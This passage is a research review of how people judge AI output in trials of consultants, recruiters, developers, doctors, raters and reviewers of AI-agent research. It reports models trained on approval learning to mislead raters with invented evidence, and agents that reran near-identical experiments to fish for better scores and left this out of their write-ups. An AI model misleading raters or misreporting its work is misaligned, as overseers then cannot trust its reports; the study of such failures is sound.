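The trial that made the jagged frontier famous took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The 758 participants, all early-career consultants at the firm, first did a task without AI to measure their ability. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and videos and documents on how to prompt it. The consultants had a reason to try hard because the firm would tell supervisors about the top 20% of performers, and the bottom 5% would lose a credit that counted towards their annual bonus.

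In one half of the trial, 385 consultants planned the launch of a new shoe. Their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas for a neglected market, dividing customers into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such tasks well from simple prompts, so they lay inside the frontier.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
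| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes taken to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |

Across the two AI groups, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and scored about 32% higher. Business students graded the work, but design students with footwear experience later graded the same work and found a larger benefit.

*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, reports that the weaker half of the consultants improved by 31% and the stronger half by 11%. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean. The researchers sorted people by their scores on the first task, and someone who did badly there partly through bad luck would tend to do better on the next task anyway.

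### The brand case

The other 373 consultants advised the head of an invented company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet that looked complete. A careful reader of the notes would find details that changed what the figures meant. When given the instructions and all the material, GPT-4 missed those details and reached the wrong conclusion.

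Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the prompting overview. On balance, GPT-4 alone misled about one in six of the consultants who would otherwise have been right, and GPT-4 with the overview misled nearly three in ten. Most consultants in both groups still chose the right brand despite the model's mistake.

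Consultants spent an average of 38 minutes on the case without AI, 31 with GPT-4, and 26 with both GPT-4 and the overview. The overview's effect on time is clearer than its effect on accuracy, which it may not have changed, since the accuracy gap between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level (p between 0.08 and 0.10). On the shoe tasks, the overview slightly raised quality. Perhaps it made people readier to use GPT-4, which would improve their work on tasks the model does well but worsen it on others.

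Other consultants and business students then rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was right. They rated AI-assisted recommendations higher whether the answer was right or wrong. Among consultants without AI, right recommendations averaged 5.95 out of 10 and wrong ones 5.33. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it, or about 7.

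A manager who judged by coherence would therefore have preferred a wrong answer from a consultant with GPT-4 to a right answer from a consultant without it. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, since only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong. But many reviewers never see the AI, only what a colleague has written with it. For them, coherence was already weak evidence that an answer was right, and in this trial it was misleading.

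The brand case was the only task outside the frontier, and the researchers refined it over several rounds of testing into one that GPT-4 would fail. The result shows that skilled people can follow AI into an error they would have avoided alone, but the trial doesn't measure how often consultants meet such cases. No consultant did both sets of tasks, so those given the brand case had not just watched GPT-4 do well on the shoe tasks. The trial therefore can't show that AI's success inside the frontier causes misplaced trust outside it. Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues also note that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier, and the models of late 2026 might well solve this one.

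### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua had earlier tested whether better AI makes people careless. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he hired 181 professional recruiters to each decide whom to interview from 44 job applications, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults who had taken a mathematics test, so he knew which candidates were good at mathematics. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

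Some recruiters had no AI. The others had AI whose recommendations were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions stated its accuracy. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, the first four without AI, and then judged 32 more without feedback. The table gives estimates for those 32, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
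|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% AI "fell asleep at the wheel", while those with the 75% AI stayed alert and did better. The evidence on time is strong, since recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% longer on each application. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the one-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was borderline significant (p of 0.05 or 0.06).

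In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the blogger Jason Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also points out that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the wording alone may have affected how much attention people paid.

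Collins's main objection is that recruiters using the 85% AI would have been more than 10 points more accurate if they had simply followed its recommendations. They followed about 74% of them. Together with their accuracy, this implies that out of every 100 recommendations, they overturned about 18 of the 85 right ones and accepted about 7 of the 15 wrong ones. Underreliance therefore caused more than twice as many mistakes as overreliance, so "asleep" poorly describes what went wrong. These figures are rough. The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that recruiters caught about 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own.

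The recruiters with the nearly perfect AI are the clearest example of underreliance. They had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases and had eight practice rounds to confirm this, yet they still went against it about 15% of the time. A recruiter might reasonably doubt such a claim from a client at first, but those who still doubted it after eight rounds were trusting their own judgement, which was right less than three-quarters of the time.

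### Developers who felt faster

Consultants and recruiters could go wrong by accepting or rejecting an answer. A reviewer can also lose time by using AI when checking and repairing its work takes longer than doing the task by hand. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this among software developers.

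Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

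The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). At that rate, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes, whereas the developers' estimate implies about 48. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

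The developers misjudged the difference AI made, although their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). Some of their time with AI went to small activities such as writing prompts, waiting for output (4% of their time) and reviewing or cleaning it up (9%), which are perhaps easier to overlook than an hour of typing. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that it was therefore faster.

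These developers did not overrely on AI in the narrow sense. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. Their finished work was of similar quality with and without AI. Careful checking protected the projects but took time. The developers' error was deciding that the task was worth giving to AI in the first place. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, developers used AI on about five in six of the tasks where they were allowed to.

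Later estimates suggest that AI saved time instead. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits (with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

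METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore left out the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and nobody knows whether those expectations were right.

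So the slowdown is limited to the tools of early 2025 and to experts working on large, familiar projects. The gap between perceived and actual speed may last longer. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, its own staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how doctors respond when a model is wrong. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors had error-free recommendations, while the other half had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output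 critically.

The group given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the flawed-advice group and 90.5% in the other, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If scores did not fall on those cases, the loss on the three with flawed advice was twice the average, at about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the model, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been even larger.

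Some of that loss may not be overreliance. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice scored lower because they followed the errors or because they lacked the good advice that helped the other group. The consultants' trial avoids this problem because its control group worked without AI. Real errors would also be much rarer than one case in two, but they might not be proportionately less harmful, because people in laboratory studies have tended to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

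### Doctors with a model that did better alone

Other trials have found that doctors make little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six complex written cases. Half had their usual reference sources, and the other half also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference of 2 points has a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

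GPT-4 did very little to improve the doctors' answers, though it scored 92% on the same cases when the researchers used it without a doctor. After adjustment, that was 16 points higher than the score of doctors using the usual sources, with a wide interval (2 to 30).

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be underreliance. Or they may have prompted GPT-4 badly and never seen the answers that scored 92%, in which case they had fewer good suggestions to reject. A hospital would need a different remedy for each problem.

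The same team got a better result when doctors decided how to manage a patient's care. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 doctors worked through five cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a later review, reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and that doctors using it spent about two minutes longer on each case. In the diagnosis trial, doctors with GPT-4 had, if anything, spent slightly less time than the others. The extra time may mean that doctors thought harder about what they read, or it may just reflect longer answers. The two trials also differed in their tasks and scoring.

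Results for doctors reading scans were similar to those of the diagnosis trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a standard answer from a language model raised radiological accuracy by 5 points, but the gain was not statistically significant (interval −1.8 to 11.8). Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

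### Software that decides how many people look

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this standard with a system in which software determines how much human reading each woman's images receive. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one system or the other.

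The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes how software assigned examinations with a high risk score to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers. At least one radiologist still read every examination, and none had to decide when the software's assessment needed a second opinion.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
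|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Epocrates reports that the difference in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.031). The 12% fall in cancers between screenings is not significant, but the researchers set out to show only that AI was no worse, and they did. Interim results had already shown that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do, according to ecancer.

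The percentages work out to about 76 more cancers found at screening when radiologists used AI (338 against 262), but only about 11 fewer found between screenings (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light later, and some might never have done harm, so the benefit to patients is probably smaller than it appears from the first row.

Several things made this tool easier to oversee than a chatbot, and a consultant who pastes a new business case into GPT-4 has none of them. The tool answered one question about one kind of image. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used a single version, Transpara 1.7.0, so the tool's abilities didn't change with each update. The researchers could also count its mistakes, because women with a missed cancer eventually received a diagnosis.

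The score used to sort the images estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, not how likely the software is to be wrong. If the software can't recognise some unusual kind of tumour, it will give those images a low score and send them to one radiologist, although they most need two. This did not make screening worse overall in the Swedish trial. Because the trial had no group with AI alone, it can't show how well the radiologists judged the software's suggestions. It shows only that the arrangement worked without requiring them to know the software's weak spots in advance.

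### One habit, two kinds of error

The consultants relied too much on GPT-4 and the recruiters relied too little on the 85% AI. Doctors did the first in one trial and perhaps the second in another. This looks like a contradiction, but a single habit could produce both results. Suppose people adopt the AI's answer with some fixed probability *w*, whether or not it is right, and otherwise go by their own judgement. If *h* is their accuracy alone and *a* is the AI's, their accuracy together is

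(1 − *w*)*h* + *wa*.

A *w* of one-sixth fits the results of the consultants who had GPT-4 but not the overview, assuming GPT-4 was always wrong on the brand case. The table uses the same value for two other trials and treats the doctors' scores as if they were accuracy rates.

| Trial | People alone | AI alone | Together, if *w* is one-sixth | Together, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants, brand case | 84.5% | 0% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
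| Recruiters with the 85% AI | 72.3% | 85% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Doctors, diagnosis with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 77.0% | 76% |

The close match is partly luck, and *w* varies between groups. It would have to be about 0.29 to fit the consultants with the prompting overview and about 0.45 to fit the recruiters with the nearly perfect AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI did slightly better than any value of *w* allows, so they may have had some ability to pick out its errors. Still, the calculation shows that whether people trust the AI too much or too little reveals little about them. With the same habit, they lose 14 points where the AI fails and gain only 2 or 3 where it would have given them 13 to 18.

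Researchers will therefore find overreliance if they choose a task the AI fails and underreliance if they choose one at which it excels. In both cases, the professionals' main problem may be difficulty telling when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

The developers fit this scheme badly because they could usually tell good code from bad, though doing so took work. The mammography trial doesn't quite fit either, because the software varied how much human attention each case received, while the scheme uses a fixed *w*.

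### Whether expertise protected them

Knowing the subject clearly didn't stop the consultants from being misled by GPT-4. They were much better than GPT-4 at the brand case but did worse when they used it, whereas in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people who outperformed an AI tended to gain from working with it. The consultants knew how to solve such a case but had no warning that GPT-4 couldn't. Those who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, but this figure covers all three groups, so it doesn't show whether experience protected anyone from the AI's mistake.

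Experienced recruiters seem to have relied less on the AI, which helped them when it was weaker and hurt them when it was nearly perfect. The nearly perfect AI raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 17 points and that of experienced ones by 11. With the 75% AI, the less experienced gained almost nothing and the experienced gained 3 points. Dell'Acqua takes this to mean that experts add most when the AI is mediocre. The pattern is plausible, but each group had only about 12 less experienced recruiters, and the recruiters rated their own experience.

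The developers slowed down most on the tasks they knew best, probably because they had less to gain from help and had knowledge of the project that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues warn that comparisons within such a small trial are only suggestive. Despite their years of experience, the developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own work, even after they had finished it.

Seniority and specialist knowledge still matter when doctors use some newer models. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then tried again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The accuracy of mid-level doctors rose from 42% to 69% and that of senior doctors from 59% to 83%, so the senior doctors kept most of their lead. Both groups evidently took good advice, though part of the gain may have come from a second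 look at the cases.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, by contrast, junior doctors and blood specialists no longer differed significantly once they had all seen a model's output. The study had only seven doctors at each level and five cases, so it could easily have missed a real difference. If the gap did close, that is welcome when the model is right, but when the model is wrong, a hospital that relies on its specialists to catch the error would want them to disagree with the model more often than their juniors do.

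Expertise may also protect people only if they form an opinion before consulting the AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians were more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but not so clearly of experienced clinicians. In the brand case, too, consultants could ask GPT-4 before reading the interview notes.

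## Studies of people who grade, correct and review advanced models' work

A rater who marks a model's wrong answer as right can affect everyone who uses the model, because developers train models on such ratings and use them to compare versions. The two best-known studies of raters' mistakes appeared in 2024 and tested models that are now obsolete, but later studies have examined parts of the problem with newer models.

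### Errors at every level of difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of people that others would expect to fail it. The researchers sorted answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which included refusals and replies that didn't address the question.

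Nearly every model got fewer questions right as the questions became harder for humans. People who expect an AI to struggle with what humans find hard were therefore partly right here, although the same assumption failed for ChatGPT on school mathematics. The range of difficulty may explain the difference, because these additions went up to 100 digits.

But the models also made mistakes on easy questions. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard ones. The only clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on everything up to medium difficulty.

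The older models often produced output that wasn't an answer, which a reviewer can discard at a glance. Such output became much rarer after developers trained models to follow instructions and please raters, and it almost disappeared in GPT-4. The models gave more correct answers, but also more wrong answers that looked sensible. They also did not decline to answer more often as questions got harder.

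Zhou and colleagues then asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether the models' answers were correct. People accepted wrong answers rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, both of which are easy to check. They could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to those questions.

### Easy questions and newer models

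Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures by models released too late for the study, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that such errors persisted, but not how common they were.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from simple benchmarks and found that almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. On most of the original benchmarks, more than half of the apparent errors came from wrong answer keys or bad questions. Some of the reported unevenness on easy questions was therefore due to the test writers' mistakes.

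Some of the errors that remain are on easy tasks. Reasoning models solved famous puzzles but tended to fail on trivially easy versions of them, partly because they had memorised the originals, according to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025). In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa" in word puzzles, while models missed them over 92% of the time.

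How hard people find a question can be a poor guide to how hard models will find it. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that a model that has no knowledge of a topic fails the easy questions too. On French trivia as a whole, models' accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. But on the six topics that models found hardest, they stayed close to chance at every level, while people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder. Only five people took the test, so the comparison is rough.

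All of these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be able to find "papa". The tests are more useful as evidence that a question's difficulty for humans can mislead a reviewer than as a guide to which questions are dangerous now.

### What happened when a model trained on approval

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects raters' accuracy.

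The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage as they did so. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

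For the passages, the researchers used two imitators, one trained on evaluations that people made without a time limit and the other on users' preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few ratings of programs to train an imitator, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, a method that resembled how the students checked programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After | All judgements that were wrong, before | After |
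|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, untimed evaluations | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after training. They used their full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they hadn't become lazy.

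The trained models made mistakes that were harder to find. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included invented evidence that looked relevant. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed every test the student wrote, and the code was harder to read.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled raters far less often. This suggests the problem was what the researchers rewarded rather than reinforcement learning itself.

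### What training can reward

The problem should be worst in fields that raters can't check, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers in every field, but approve 20% of wrong answers in a field they can check and 85% in one they can't. If a model becomes 10 percentage points more accurate, its approval rate rises by 7 points in the first field but by only half a point in the second. If a model that is right half the time in the second field instead makes its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 90% of them, its approval rate rises by 2.5 points, five times as much as it would from the 10-point gain in accuracy.

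This kind of training would make a model more accurate on work that raters can check and more persuasive on work they can't. The model's competence would become more uneven, and its weak areas would become harder to see.

Wen and colleagues showed that training on a stand-in for approval can make small models' errors more convincing to real people under time pressure. Extending this result to today's commercial models is an inference, since their developers also use other kinds of training and may give raters more time or choose better ones.

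More recent evidence supports one step in the argument, that raters approve fluent errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators mostly gave positive scores even to contradictory or outdated content. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of questions about digital circuits, students labelled a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgements on seven questions. They were judging which model had the right answer, which may have encouraged them to pick one even when none did. The consultants' graders had likewise preferred AI-assisted recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right.

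Training models for a quality people like can also make them less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, with the largest increase on medical questions. Training on raters' approval could have a similar effect if raters reward warmth, but the researchers trained these models for warmth directly.

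AI judges also approve work that they should reject. In one test in *OSReward* (2026), eight AI judges assessed whether agents had completed tasks on a computer, and 88% of the judges' errors were wrong approvals. Most of these were on long tasks and in applications where the result was hard to verify. Accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on tasks of more than 16 steps, because the last few screenshots couldn't show whether the agent had done everything.

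### Raters with a model's help

A model might help raters find errors they can't find alone. The idea looked promising in 2022, when *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* found that people who consulted a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On one of the two tests, though, these teams were noticeably worse than people or models alone at judging how likely their answers were to be right.

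In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested help from newer models. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Three raters voted on each question. Without help they were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. The researchers chose tasks because models found them difficult, so this near-tie is weak evidence about models in general.

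The raters and Sonnet made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the questions, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a supervisor who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78%.

In one form of help, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| Help from | Raters right where that model was wrong, without help | With help | Raters right overall, without help | With help |
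|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, suggesting answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini, dividing up the question | 36.2% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

The models' suggestions made almost no difference to raters' average accuracy. Raters agreed with the models more often, which made them more accurate where the models were right and less accurate where the models were wrong. Out of every 100 questions, unaided raters correctly answered about 13 that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 7 when they had Sonnet's suggestions. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this decline, which matters because the main reason for having an overseer is to catch errors.

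With either kind of help, raters also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans among the more detailed ones (81% or 85%, down from 90%) and approved more of the safe ones. This is consistent with raters simply becoming more willing to approve plans.

Offering alternatives didn't solve this. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters seldom picked the right one. On two of the question sets, they did so only 11% and 16% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first. Perhaps Sonnet gave the best-sounding reasons for its top-ranked answer.

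Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. The helper models also had no web search, while the comparison scores came from models that could search on the factual questions. That may partly explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered raters' accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions.

### Debate

A person who hears only one side has to find its flaws unaided. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and each can strengthen its case by pointing out the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in five experiments with 507 people, who judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether people had raised safety concerns about "mirror life". One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued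 for a false one, each making three short arguments.

The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before they read the debate to 57.6% afterwards. A single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the statements, sometimes the false one, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The 16-point rise probably makes debate look better than it was. Judges who read a debate started 10 points below those who had an adviser and finished 9 points above them. They were also choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of judges who took a weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The evidence is very weak (p = 1.0) for Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carried over to related questions.

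Debate was less dependable when an AI judged it. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting but seems to have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that helps human judges will also help a cheaper model that replaces them.

Earlier results were mixed too. Carro and colleagues recount that debate helped when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. Without such an advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A 2026 study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

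### False alarms and shared blind spots

A critic can also object to correct answers. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) tested this with AI models cleaning up tables of data, without human judges. Having a second model challenge the first tended to help with detecting errors in cells, where the models could check each objection against the table. One model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.64. But the criticism did more harm than good when the models had to fill in missing values, because the critic couldn't verify its objections.

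The same distinction should matter to a human reviewer, although this experiment doesn't show it. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm about a table cell in a moment, but might need a day to check a false objection to a study's design, and may reject correct work if they can't settle the question.

A critic is also less useful if it has the same blind spots as the model it criticises. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than either model's were with people's (about 0.41). *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different families of models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and agreement between the two could reassure a reviewer about a wrong answer.

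Critics might still help where both models are weak, because a model that would give the wrong answer itself could detect a gap in another model's argument. But Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had mostly not tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors, where raters most need help.

### Reviewing AI research

AI companies want agents to carry out whole research projects, and someone must then decide whether to believe the agents' reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

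After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The models had rerun almost identical experiments, which makes a good score more likely to occur by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

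The problem with these write-ups was mostly what they omitted, so a reviewer could have read them closely without finding a plainly false sentence. Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves. Newer models whose training data probably included the human invention scored higher, but GPT-6 Astra's write-up still omitted that its method came from existing work.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which experts rejected AI agents' papers. The researchers took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The experts who graded the results had written the original papers, so they were unusually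 well placed to judge the agents' work.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors gave the two papers only 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and then drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

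This surprised the team. Before seeing the results, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix. Four expected an agent to misreport an experiment, but Kirgis and colleagues found no misreported results in the final papers. Epoch's results might have differed because its agents were trying to beat a score rather than write a paper, or because the models were different.

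The experiment also tested AI reviewers. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it found many of the flaws that the experts later raised. But it listed serious flaws among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, the results can't show whether the agents' own reviewer could recognise a good one.

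Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. But when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in ordinary peer review, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Thorough review also takes a lot of time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that its team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs.

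Reviewers who see only the finished paper may miss even worse problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described, and cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks.

One remedy is to have people check the work before the final draft. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a social science workflow in which people could stop a project at set points. The workflow sharply reduced critical failures, most of all on a historical dataset that rarely appears in the published literature, where models' knowledge is probably weakest. Many projects still failed to show that they could separate cause from coincidence.

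AI can still be useful to researchers who supervise it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from a METR investigation that AI is already dramatically speeding up progress at Anthropic. An agent that can do the engineering but can't judge a research design could save an expert a lot of time, as long as the expert doesn't take competent engineering as a sign that the conclusions are sound.

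## Usage records, surveys and documented failures

Competent engineering can hide an unsound conclusion in ordinary office work too. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 employees of a large technology company think aloud while using an AI agent to analyse data (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*). The study shows in detail how people check an agent's work, but it covers only 20 people for half an hour each. Usage logs cover far more people and surveys cover more kinds of work, but neither usually shows whether the work was right.

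### Twenty professionals and a hidden flaw

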